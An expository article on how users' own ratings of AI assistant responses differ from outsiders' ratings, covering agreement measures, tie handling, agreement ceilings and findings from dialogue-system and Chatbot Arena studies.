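# How users' own ratings of AI assistant responses differ from outsiders' ratings of the same responses

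## What is a user's rating, what is an outsider's, and how is the gap measured?

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on ratings of the assistants' responses, and researchers use these ratings to rank models. A rating can come from the user who asked for the response or from an outsider who reads it afterwards, and the two can disagree.

A user's rating can differ from an outsider's because the user knows what the prompt meant, while the outsider has to guess. One real prompt in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reads, "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The user wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film, and so would prefer a response that names the actress. An outsider who sees only the prompt would probably prefer a response explaining that the boy and girl in the story have no names, since that answers the more obvious reading. In the paper, an AI judge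 (a language model that rates or compares responses) passed a "no names" answer even though it had a reference answer about the film. This was the only error in the 30 verdicts that the researchers checked by hand. They found the answer hard to fault, though they thought a real user might well have noticed the misunderstanding and followed up.

A first-party rating comes from the person who wrote the prompt or held the conversation. A third-party rating of the same response comes from an outsider, meaning a crowdworker, expert or AI model that did not write the prompt. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, used the same two terms for chatbot conversations. Participants chatted with a bot and rated it straight afterwards, and other people later rated the transcripts.

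*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) separates the rater's perspective (first-person or third-party) from the criterion, which may be quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment. Outsiders can have preferences too. A reader may dislike a kind of story and still think a particular one is good. So if a study compares users' enjoyment ratings with outsiders' accuracy ratings, any gap it finds could come from the difference in perspective or the difference in criterion.

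### Preference labels and the people who give them

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a rater thinks is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset in which participants rated responses to their own prompts. One participant asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the office can change hands. The label records that the participant preferred the second response. Developers collect comparisons like this because people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

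OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example of how ratings are used to train an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (36 for a ranking of nine) and trained a reward model, a language model that outputs a single score instead of text, to score the preferred response in each pair higher. The assistant then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant toward answers that score well. No person rates the answers at this last stage, so the contractors' tastes and misreadings reach the assistant through the reward model, along with their good judgement.

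Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the contractors could not question. The contractors were instructed to infer the customer's intent as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", so a labeler could take a prompt to mean something the user did not intend. Skipping unclear prompts also removes the ones that outsiders understand least, where a large gap between users' and outsiders' ratings seems likely.

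Chatbot Arena, by contrast, collects labels from the people who wrote the prompts. On its public website, a visitor types any prompt, sees two anonymous responses side by side and votes for one (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The labels in Anthropic's HH dataset are also first-party, because the workers who chose between responses had written the messages themselves, but these workers were paid to chat. By Chiang and colleagues' count, 143 people produced HH's 338,704 conversations, while about 90,000 produced the Arena's 243,329. The participants in Svikhnushina and Pu's study were even less like ordinary users, because each played a role with an emotion and a situation that the researchers had assigned. All these people count as first parties, but they differed greatly in how much they needed the answer.

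In other datasets, such as UltraFeedback and Nectar, AI models do the rating. Chiang and colleagues describe these two as synthetic approximations of human preferences. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) instructs an AI judge to predict which response "human expert annotators" will favor. A judge that did this perfectly would reproduce the outsider's rating, including any errors caused by not knowing what the user wanted.

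### Three different gaps

Suppose a user rates two responses 5 and 4 out of 5, and an outsider rates them 4 and 3. The outsider is stricter but prefers the same response, which is a gap in level. If the outsider rates them 3 and 4 instead, the two people prefer different responses, which is a gap in order. A gap in system ranking appears only in averages, when users as a group rate assistant A above assistant B and outsiders rate B above A.

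The three gaps have different consequences. A gap in level does not affect a reward model trained on comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons carry information only about differences between scores. A gap in order does change the model's training data. Someone deciding which assistant to buy can tolerate many gaps in order, as long as they cancel out.

Differences between users' and outsiders' ratings often cancel, at least in part, when scores are averaged. In Svikhnushina and Pu's data, ratings by users and human outsiders correlated at only 0.32 across individual conversations, but at 0.97 when scores were averaged for each chatbot. The 0.97 may overstate the agreement, because there were only four chatbots, and one that stands far apart from the rest can produce a high correlation almost by itself. When the researchers correlated the chatbots' ranks instead of their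 scores, the figure fell to 0.61 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Agreement, kappa, correlation

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives it as the standard way to check an AI judge against people: count the matching verdicts and divide by the number of items. Its defect is that raters can match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement rate and C is the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each verdict, then

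κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Suppose a user and an outsider each approve 80 of 100 responses. If they chose at random, both would approve 64% of the time and both would reject 4% of the time, so C is 0.68. An observed agreement of 68% then gives a kappa of 0, and 84% gives a kappa of 0.5.

On scales with several points, a weighted kappa accounts for near misses by penalising each disagreement according to its size, often by the square of the distance. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) shows how much this can affect a result. Its AI judges matched the pooled verdict of five experts exactly on 92% of items for one criterion, with a kappa of 0.82. For another criterion, with five levels, exact agreement was only 66.7%, but the weighted kappa was 0.84 because the judge was within one level of the experts on 98.5% of the items. Some studies report the distance separately,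 as in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), which gives the mean distance between users' and third parties' scores next to the agreement ratio.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. Neither is affected by a constant gap between the two sets, so an outsider who always scores one point below the user has a correlation of 1 with that user and an exact agreement rate of zero. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of the 54 AI judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also met the study's standard on kappa.

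The usual measure for reward models is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the human label. It is an agreement rate with a machine as one of the raters, and it measures only which response ranks higher, not by how much.

### What happens to ties

Many studies let raters call a comparison a tie, and how ties are treated can change an agreement rate by more than most of the effects researchers look for. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare responses to MT-bench, a set of 80 questions the researchers had written. Nobody involved needed the answers, so MT-bench has no users in the ordinary sense, and all its human raters are outsiders. The researchers reported each agreement rate twice, once counting ties as a third verdict and once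 excluding any comparison that either rater had called a tie. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system for emotional support, does the same for pairs of AI judges.

| Raters | Ties count as a verdict | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Two random raters | 33% | 50% |
| Two people, MT-bench, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-bench, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| gpt-4o-mini and deepseek-v4-flash, MindTailor | 66% | 82% |
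| gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, MindTailor | 71% | 86% |
| deepseek-v4-flash and glm-4.5-air, MindTailor | 76% | 91% |

The higher chance level explains only part of the rise. After correcting for the agreement expected from random raters, agreement between two people on MT-bench still rises from about 0.45 to 0.62 on a kappa-like scale. The rest comes from selection, because removing ties drops the comparisons that at least one person found too close to call. These made up about a third of the 721 pairs of votes, leaving 479. Agreement of 66% in one paper and 85% in another may therefore describe the same two raters, depending on whether ties are counted.

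Chatbot Arena lets voters who prefer neither response choose "tie" or "both are bad". A vote of "both are bad" also gives information about the responses' absolute quality, which a researcher loses by counting it as a tie.

### Why agreement needs a ceiling

If users and outsiders agree 74% of the time, whether that is high or low depends on how often outsiders agree with one another, which is the usual ceiling for such a figure. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who supplied their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of contractors 77.3% of the time. Their reward models predicted the training contractors' preferences with 72.4% pairwise accuracy, about as well as one contractor predicted another. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), a study of Amazon's Alexa, there was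 a real gap between users and outsiders, as annotators' ratings correlated at 0.94 with one another's but at 0.76 with users'.

The ceiling has to be calculated in the same way as the figure it is compared with. Researchers often pool several people's ratings into a median or majority and then compare an AI judge with the pooled label. Pooling averages out individual slips, so the pooled label is easier to agree with than a single person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects published results on software tasks. In one dataset, nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The students agreed with one another at 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for any number of raters, and the AI judge agreed with their median at 0.28, so the judge appeared to do better than the students. When each student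 was instead compared with the median of the other eight, the human figure rose to 0.40. This removed the judge's apparent lead, although with so few items its shortfall was not statistically significant. Likewise, if a study compares a user with the majority of a panel of outsiders, the ceiling should be the agreement between one outsider and the majority of the others.

Sorting items by how much outsiders disagree also biases comparisons between those outsiders and other raters. On the code summaries that human raters disputed most, GPT-4-turbo seemed far closer to the human consensus than the humans were. When He and colleagues put a held-out human in GPT-4-turbo's place, they found a lead of similar size. The items were classed as disputed because certain raters disagreed on them, so those raters are bound to show poor agreement there. A user would have the same spurious advantage over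 them as any other rater whose scores weren't used in the sorting.

A second limit on agreement, which studies measure far less often, is how consistently users agree with their own earlier ratings. An outsider can't be expected to match a user's judgement more reliably than the user would. Raters are less settled than a single rating suggests. When raters in the MT-bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning, and they were willing to switch in 34% of cases. Because these raters were shown an argument, the figure probably overstates how often raters would change their minds if they were simply asked again.

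### The shared-answer model

A small model turns agreement rates into something easier to interpret. Assume that one response in each pair is truly the better one and that everybody is trying to pick it. The outsider succeeds with probability p and the user with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq, and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). So

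agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In an invented example, experts agree with each other 82% of the time. If each is right with the same probability p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.82, so p is either 0.9 or 0.1. Experts are presumably right more often than they are wrong, so p = 0.9. If a user who is right with probability q agrees with these experts 74% of the time, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.74, which gives q = 0.8.

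Under the model, a gap of only eight points, between 82% and 74%, corresponds to an error rate of 20% instead of 10%. The ceiling is not a strict upper limit, because a user who never erred would agree with one of these experts 90% of the time, more often than the experts agree among themselves. The model also reproduces the pooling problem. A majority of three such experts is right about 97% of the time, so a user with the 20% error rate agrees with the majority 78% of the time, and a fourth expert would agree with it 88% of the time. Comparing the user's 78% with the experts' original 82% would therefore make the gap look less than half its actual size.

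The independence assumption is doubtful. If the experts all overrate long answers, for example, they will agree with one another more often than their accuracy warrants, and the model will overestimate p.

A worse weakness is that the model assumes a single right answer, so it counts every real difference in what people want as an error. Another user might never misjudge their own needs but, on one prompt in five, want the response that the experts' standard ranks lower. This user would agree with an expert 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. That is the same rate as for the user who is careless on one prompt in five, and researchers couldn't distinguish the two with any number of single votes.

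Such differences in what people want seem to be common. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected corrections and complaints that users had made in real conversations. One user asked for a pasta recipe and only later said that it should be vegan. The researchers had an AI model decide whether each piece of feedback held a lesson for everyone who might ask the same question, and it judged that 47.9% did. A human checker marked 86.1% of a sample of these decisions as correct. The rest of the feedback is not all personal taste, since some complaints contain nothing that anyone could act on, but a model that treats the vegan's objection as a mistake misdescribes it. He and colleagues argue that a single correct rating may not exist for subjective criteria, and they call the assumption that one does the "ground-truth illusion".

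Having both users judge the same pairs again helps tell them apart. If the careless user's mistakes are independent each time, their two sets of votes will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while the user with unusual preferences will vote the same way again. But a user who believes something false today will probably still believe it next week, so that mistake will look like a stable preference.

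### What a good paired design needs

In a paired design, the same responses get both a first-party and a third-party rating. If users rate one batch of conversations and outsiders rate another, a difference in averages may only mean that one batch was better, and nobody can compare how the two groups order the responses.

Users and outsiders must also answer the same question on the same scale. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) had annotators read developers' conversations with a coding assistant and label how satisfied the developer seemed, explicitly not whether the assistant's output was correct. Such labels measure how well an outsider can read a user's mood, and would be weak evidence of whether the outsider liked the code. The question can also change within one project. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness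 and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

If only one outsider rates each item, no ceiling can be calculated. Two outsiders are enough to calculate an agreement rate among outsiders, and He et al. consider four the minimum for usefully comparing one held-out rater with the rest.

The user should judge at least some items twice, with the order of the responses shuffled and enough time between votes to forget the first. Timing also matters because users learn things after they rate. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer for someone, an AI model plays the user and has access to the full need behind the request. Two human annotators see the dialogue and the result but not the original task. When the agent delivered its work, the annotators' ratings were within one point of the simulated user's on 77.7% and 79.9% of outputs. After the simulated user had checked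 the work, the figure was 64.6%.

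## What did paired studies of earlier dialogue systems find?

Most of the chatbots and voice assistants in these studies are now obsolete, but the paired designs are still among the most direct.

Researchers had already made a similar comparison for web search. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared relevance judgements from people who had set a search topic, experts in the task who had not set the topic, and people who were neither. The groups agreed little on which documents were relevant, but swapping one group for another changed the search systems' scores and rankings only slightly. Those changes were consistent, however, and Bailey and colleagues doubted that the third group could replace the people who set the topics. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track*, organisers then gave outside judges more context, including the final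 reply to the person who had asked. In *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document*, Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the searcher's goal, clicks and reading times. Its usefulness labels correlated slightly better with the searchers' own (0.38) than outsiders' usefulness labels (0.35) or relevance labels (0.32) did. By average distance, however, the outsiders' usefulness labels were slightly closer to the searchers' (0.92 grades, against 0.98 for GPT-4o).

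### Single responses and whole conversations

Outsiders matched users best when they rated one response at a time. In a 2019 Amazon study, eight people pursued 30 set goals with the voice assistant Alexa. For half the goals, the users rated each response by itself from 1 to 5. For the other half, they rated the conversation so far after each response. Three annotators then listened to the recordings and rated 950 turns using the first method, and three others rated 700 turns using the second.

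The study appears in two papers, *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* and a longer version, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019). In both, users' ratings of single responses had a correlation of 0.76 with the annotators' mean rating. For ratings of the conversation so far, the correlation was only 0.36 in the shorter paper and 0.32 in the longer one.

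Part of this drop comes from the annotators' disagreements with one another. On single responses they correlated at 0.94, but on the conversation so far at only 0.20 in Bodigutla and colleagues' version. A standard correction estimates how much this matters. If k outsiders correlate with one another at r on average, the reliability of their mean rating is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Dividing the observed correlation with users by √R estimates what it would be without the outsiders' noise. For three annotators who correlate at 0.20, R is 0.43, and the correlation with users rises from 0.32 to about 0.49. For single responses, it rises only from 0.76 to 0.77. The outsiders' noise therefore explains roughly a third of the gap between the two correlations. The annotators also had trouble identifying the user's goal. When they marked the points at which users turned to a new goal, their kappa was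 only 0.16.

The 0.76 probably overstates how closely outsiders' ratings usually match users' own. The annotators had instructions to treat the user's next move, such as an irritated rephrasing, as evidence about the response. Someone who sees only a prompt and a response lacks that evidence. The users were also pursuing goals that the researchers had set, so they had few private wishes for an outsider to miss. The study also had only eight users.

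The difference between single responses and whole conversations also appears, on a smaller scale, in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. The 51 users, who were students and staff at a university, brought their own questions. A person with access to search engines wrote the responses in place of an AI system. Users rated every turn and the whole conversation from 0 to 4, and groups of three outsiders did the same from the transcripts. The outsiders' median rating matched the user's on 39% of turns and 33% of conversations. Many of the mismatches were between the top two grades, satisfied and highly satisfied. When those grades were merged, agreement rose to 68% of turns and 62% of conversations.

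The researchers also checked whether outsiders ranked a user's conversations in the same order as the user did. When the user had given two conversations different grades, the outsiders ranked them the same way in 71% or 77% of cases, depending on how the researchers combined the three outsiders' grades. For pairs of turns, the figure was about 74%. Since outsiders matched the user's exact grade only a third of the time, much of the disagreement was over how high the grades should be rather than which conversation or turn was better.

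### Does it help if outsiders agree with one another?

In the conversational search study, discussion brought the outsiders into agreement with one another but not much closer to the user. They first reconsidered their grades alone, then saw one another's grades, and finally met to discuss their remaining disagreements about whole conversations. Their kappa rose from −0.13, which is worse than chance, to 0.96, while their agreement with the user started at 33% and was no higher than 38% at the end.

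Outsiders' agreement was a better predictor of the user's grade when they reached it independently. When all three outsiders gave the same grade before any discussion, the user had given it too in 62% of conversations, or 91% with the top two grades merged. When one of the three dissented, a majority vote would discard the dissenting grade, though the user agreed with the dissenter in 37% of those conversations.

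The researchers also took pairs of conversations by the same user, one satisfactory and one not, and tried to predict which was satisfactory. They were right 65% of the time using the outsiders' original ratings of the whole conversations, 70% with the best model built on the outsiders' ratings of turns, and 86% to 88% with models built on the user's own ratings of turns, which serve as a rough ceiling. Some of this advantage comes from timing, because users rated the turns and the conversation in one sitting, so a good mood would raise both. The difference is still large enough to suggest that users' turn ratings carry information that the outsiders' ratings lack.

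In *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023), outsiders were consistent from the start. The study used Hazumi, a set of video recordings of Japanese small talk between members of the public and an on-screen character controlled by a hidden operator. In the main analysis, five outsiders judged how much the participant was enjoying each exchange, across 13,226 exchanges from 155 participants. Only 60 participants, some from an earlier round of recordings, rated their own enjoyment of each exchange. For them, the correlation between the participant's ratings and the outsiders' average rating averaged 0.43 but ranged from 0.01 to 0.79.

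All 155 participants and their outsiders also filled in an 18-item questionnaire on rapport, which asked, for example, whether the conversation was boring. Averaged over the items, their answers correlated at 0.34. The reliability of the outsiders' average was between 0.81 and 0.88, so correcting for their noise raises the correlation only to about 0.37. Noise among the outsiders therefore explains very little of the gap here, unlike in the Alexa study.

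Komatani and colleagues argue that outsiders go by a simple impression of whether a conversation is going well, while participants make finer distinctions. A single factor accounted for 79% of the variation in the outsiders' answers to the 18 items, but only 48% in the participants' answers. However, the researchers had first averaged the five outsiders' answers, which may explain some of the apparent simplicity because it removed individual quirks from the outsiders' answers only. The low correlations also partly reflect how well people hide boredom, since the outsiders were guessing at another person's enjoyment instead of rating the system themselves.

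### Comparing conversations held by different users

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, compared customers' ratings with experts' ratings. They used 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams building social chatbots. After each conversation, the customer rated how likely they were to talk to the chatbot again on a scale of one to five. Customers gave a 5 in 44% of conversations. An expert read 50 of these and rated 27 of them 4 or lower.

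Two researchers then read pairs of conversations and chose the one after which they, as the user, would be more likely to come back. On 403 pairs, their choice contradicted the customers' scores about a third of the time. The rate depended heavily on how far apart the two scores were:

| Difference between customers' scores | Pairs on which experts chose the lower-scored conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
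| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

A one-point difference between two customers' scores predicted which conversation an expert would prefer about as well as a coin toss. The experts agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.83. Liang and colleagues dropped pairs that the experts could not decide between, which presumably removed some of the closest calls and made both the experts and the customers look more consistent than they were.

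The main weakness is that the two scores in a pair would almost always have come from different customers, neither of whom had compared the two conversations. If one customer gives a 5 to anything tolerable and another reserves it for something special, a 5 from the first and a 4 from the second are poor evidence about which conversation went better. Even an expert who understood both customers perfectly would contradict some of the scores. The fall from 45% to 16% fits this explanation, since differences in how people use a scale can easily outweigh a gap of one point but seldom a gap of four. It also fits carelessness by customers, and the data cannot separate the two. In the conversational search study, where both conversations in a pair came from the same user, outsiders reversed the user's order only about a quarter of the time.

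### Comparing whole chatbots

Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, report that customers' ratings of Alexa Prize chatbots varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on a five-point scale, where the maximum possible is 2. The wording of the task also affected the ratings. Customers gave an average of 3, while more than 2,000 people whom Amazon had recruited to rate their conversations for engagement gave 2.4. Both groups were rating their own conversations, so the 0.6-point difference is not a gap between users and outsiders.

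*Conversational AI* (2018) reports another result from the competition, a correlation of 0.93 between the average ratings that customers and Amazon employees gave to 15 chatbots. The employees had talked to the chatbots themselves, so the correlation is not direct evidence about outsiders' ratings.

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) also reports low agreement on Alexa Prize conversations. It attributes this finding to a paper by Venkatesh and colleagues and describes it as disagreement between employees and customers. Liang and colleagues attribute a similar finding to the same Venkatesh paper but describe it as disagreement among users. The finding should carry little weight because it comes without figures and the two accounts differ on who disagreed with whom.

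Finch and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on 400 conversations with four chatbots. The users were 46 students, who rated each conversation after 30 turns and chose the better one after every two conversations. Three groups of outsiders did the same from transcripts: eight students from the same university, 32 crowdworkers and three chatbot developers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for judgements of overall quality.

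| Raters compared | Ratings | Choices between two conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User and crowdworker | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| User and outside student | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| User and developer | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Two crowdworkers | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Two outside students | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| Two developers | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Users' ratings agreed with crowdworkers' only a little less than crowdworkers' ratings agreed with one another, so most of the disagreement between a user and a crowdworker would also have occurred between two crowdworkers. The gap looks wider for students and developers, but their figures are based on very little data. Two outside students rated the same conversation only 37 times, and two developers only 25 times. For choices, the counts were 19 and 11, so small that agreement could reach 1.00 in one group and fall below zero in another.

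The groups agreed more closely about whole chatbots. Finch and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how far apart each group rated each pair of chatbots. Developers saw bigger differences between chatbots than any other group. Between any two of the other groups, these distances rarely differed by more than 0.2. The researchers call such differences minor, which is a little optimistic because the average distance between two chatbots on overall quality was only about 0.4.

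Systems can also rank differently when people use them than when they are tested alone. Lee and colleagues compared how accurately four language models answered multiple-choice questions alone with how accurately people answered with each model's help. On nutrition, a small model called TextBabbage was the worst of the four alone but tied for best as an assistant. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best alone and Jumbo the worst, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Each subject had only six questions, so chance may have produced some of these reversals.

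These quiz results don't compare paired ratings, because no outsider judged the responses users received. A crossword test in the same study comes closer. Users rated TextDavinci as significantly more helpful than the other models, but it significantly improved their letter accuracy on only one of five puzzles. That test still compares users' opinions with a performance score, so it can't separate the effect of who judges from the effect of what is measured.

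### The role-playing study

Svikhnushina and Pu made the most direct comparison of users with outsiders at both levels. They started with 1,920 existing conversations in which role-playing participants had talked for six turns with one of four chatbots (Blender, MIME, MEED and Plain). The participants had then rated the chatbot's politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and sense, and given the conversation an overall rating on a three-point scale. Svikhnushina and Pu recruited 441 crowdworkers to read the conversations and answer the same questions, with three readers for each conversation.

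The readers' correlation of 0.32 with participants on individual conversations is less surprising given how little the readers agreed with one another. Their alpha was 0.05 for politeness and 0.11 for the overall rating. They may have disagreed partly because they rushed. Svikhnushina and Pu rejected a quarter of the assignments that workers submitted, which left 720. Those 720 supplied three readings of each of 1,920 conversations, so each assignment must have covered eight conversations. Workers took 7.6 minutes per assignment on average, or less than a minute to read each conversation and answer every question about it.

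Correcting for the outsiders' noise makes a large difference here. If the 0.32 is based on the average of the three readers, and the alpha of 0.11 is close to the correlation between two of them, then the average has a reliability of 0.27 and the corrected correlation with participants is about 0.62. This rough estimate suggests that the readers' unreliability accounts for much of the weak correlation. A panel of slower, more careful readers might have agreed with participants considerably more.

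GPT-4 reached 0.59 on the same conversations. Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that the model, given detailed instructions, approximates participants' ratings better than human readers do. That is true of these readers, and by the same rough arithmetic, it would take several dozen of them per conversation to match GPT-4, which is a practical advantage for the model. But 0.59 is no higher than the readers' corrected figure, so GPT-4's ratings may have been more consistent than the readers' without capturing participants' views any better. The comparison was also uneven, because Svikhnushina and Pu gave GPT-4 instructions from a method they had designed to approximate participants' ratings.

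Participants' ratings differed clearly between positive and negative situations, but readers' ratings did not. The F statistic, which is larger when a difference stands out more clearly from the noise, was 43.17 for participants and 0.87 for readers. Noise in the readers' ratings does not fully explain this gap. For differences between chatbots, the readers' F was about a third of the participants' (85.12 against 257.92). If the readers had only been noisier, their F for the type of situation should also have been about a third of the participants', or around 14, which would still have been easy to detect. Something about how the chatbots handled different emotions therefore seems to have affected participants but not readers.

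It is hard to say what that was, because the participants were acting. A person who plays someone in grief knows the facts of the situation but doesn't need comforting. Real users would have more at stake and more private context that an outsider could miss, so the gap may well be larger in ordinary use.

When ratings were averaged for each chatbot, the correlation with participants' ratings was 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.97 for the readers. The rank correlations differed more, at 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for the readers. The readers' ratings clearly separated only one chatbot from the rest, so that chatbot may account for much of their 0.97 correlation.

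### Why averages agree when single ratings do not

There is less evidence from dialogue than there seems to be for the usual conclusion that users and outsiders agree weakly on single conversations but strongly on whole systems. Only two of these dialogue studies, one by Svikhnushina and Pu and one by Finch and colleagues, compared the two groups at both levels on the same conversations, and each included just four chatbots. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) adds some support from web search. It had two new people judge every topic in a standard search test, and found low agreement among judges but stable rankings of the search systems.

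The pattern is also what simple arithmetic predicts. A rating depends partly on how good the chatbot generally is, and partly on how this conversation went and who is rating it. Suppose that differences between chatbots account for a share V of the variation in ratings and everything else for the remaining share W. Suppose also that users and outsiders agree about how good the chatbots generally are and about nothing else. If each chatbot's average covers n conversations, the expected correlation between the users' averages and the outsiders' is roughly

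V / (V + W/n)

If V is 0.1 and W is 0.9, the correlation is 0.1 for single ratings (n = 1) and 0.98 for averages over 480 conversations per chatbot, the number in Svikhnushina and Pu's data. So the averages can correlate almost perfectly even if outsiders can't tell a chatbot's good conversations from its bad ones.

Even a correlation across single conversations can overstate how well outsiders' ratings match users' ratings if it pools several chatbots. Judging by the F statistics, the choice of chatbot accounted for about 32% of the variation in participants' ratings and 13% of the variation in readers' ratings. This alone would produce a correlation of about 0.2 (the square root of 0.32 × 0.13), so it may account for more than half of the 0.32 correlation between readers' and participants' ratings.

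Alexa Prize ratings vary so much that it can take many conversations to tell which of two chatbots customers rate higher on average. For example, two chatbots' true averages might differ by 0.2 points, with the standard deviation of 1.5 that Venkatesh and colleagues report. If one customer rates each, the better chatbot will get the higher rating only about 54% of the time, ignoring ties. With 1,000 ratings each, it will have the higher average more than 99% of the time.

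Averaging cancels only disagreements that are random across systems. If outsiders like long responses more than users do, and one chatbot writes longer responses than another, more ratings will not remove the bias. Nor would averaging remove the small but consistent shifts that Bailey and colleagues found in search rankings. Averages are also less useful when systems perform similarly. On the test in *Variations in Relevance Judgments*, the judges disagreed so much that the best search systems could not be distinguished from human judges. The paper puts a reasonable upper limit at about 0.81 on a ranking measure whose maximum is 1, and suggests that systems with higher scores may have overfitted to the original judges' labels.

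Liang and colleagues point out that averaging many noisy customer ratings can establish which chatbot is better, but not which individual conversations went badly. A developer who wants to find and fix those conversations needs each rating to be reliable.

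## How often do outsiders agree with the people who vote in AI arenas?

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, had collected more than five million votes by early 2026, according to Arena (2026). These are first-party ratings, since voters write their own prompts. Voters can keep chatting with both models until they are ready to choose, and they see the models' names only after voting. Chiang and colleagues also removed conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, so that voters couldn't favor a brand.

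The site turns votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. If two models have strengths a and b, the first beats the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models of equal strength each have an even chance of winning a vote, and a model that is stronger by 1.1 has a 75% chance. The leaderboard uses the strengths that best fit the recorded votes, counting careless and careful votes equally.

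### Who votes, and why?

Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) studied the version of the site that accepts images. Judging by the languages and topics, they think most of its users live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in scientific or technical fields. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, about a quarter of the prompts involve coding and slightly more than half are in English.

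People visit AI arenas mainly for free access to commercial models. Nobody pays them to vote, and they already have their answer by the time they do. Curiosity about which models they were talking to gives them a reason to vote, but not to vote carefully.

Many voters may also have little need for the answer. Besides battles, the site offers direct chat with a model of the visitor's choice. Chou and colleagues found more homework and diagram questions in direct chats, and more humor, captions and creative writing in battles. They suspect that people use direct chat to get free help with everyday tasks. If so, many of the votes come from people who are playing with the models or testing them, for instance with riddles whose answers they usually already know.

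### Human experts

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes they had collected by giving 160 battles to graduate students at Berkeley, whom they call experts. Each battle compared a response from GPT-4-Turbo with one from a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts did not know which model had written which response. They were told to check facts with a search engine, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle. GPT-4 also judged the battles.

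| Raters | Agreement, Llama battles | Approximate kappa | Agreement, GPT-3.5 battles | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter and first expert | 72.8% | −0.07 | 73.8% | 0.20 |
| Voter and second expert | 77.8% | 0.18 | 83.1% | 0.42 |
| Voter and GPT-4 | 75.6% | 0.24 | 75.6% | 0.29 |
| Two experts | 89.8% | 0.51 | 79.4% | 0.16 |

Chiang and colleagues conclude from the agreement rates that the votes are of decent quality. But high agreement was easy to reach because voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of its battles with Llama. Excluding ties, someone who always picked GPT-4-Turbo would have matched the voters more often than either expert did.

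The kappas in the table are estimated from how often each rater chose GPT-4-Turbo, again excluding ties. They suggest that voters and experts agreed only weakly about which battles GPT-4-Turbo lost. In the Llama battles, the experts agreed with each other 12 to 17 percentage points more often than with the voters, but in the GPT-3.5 battles, one expert agreed more often with the voters than with the other expert.

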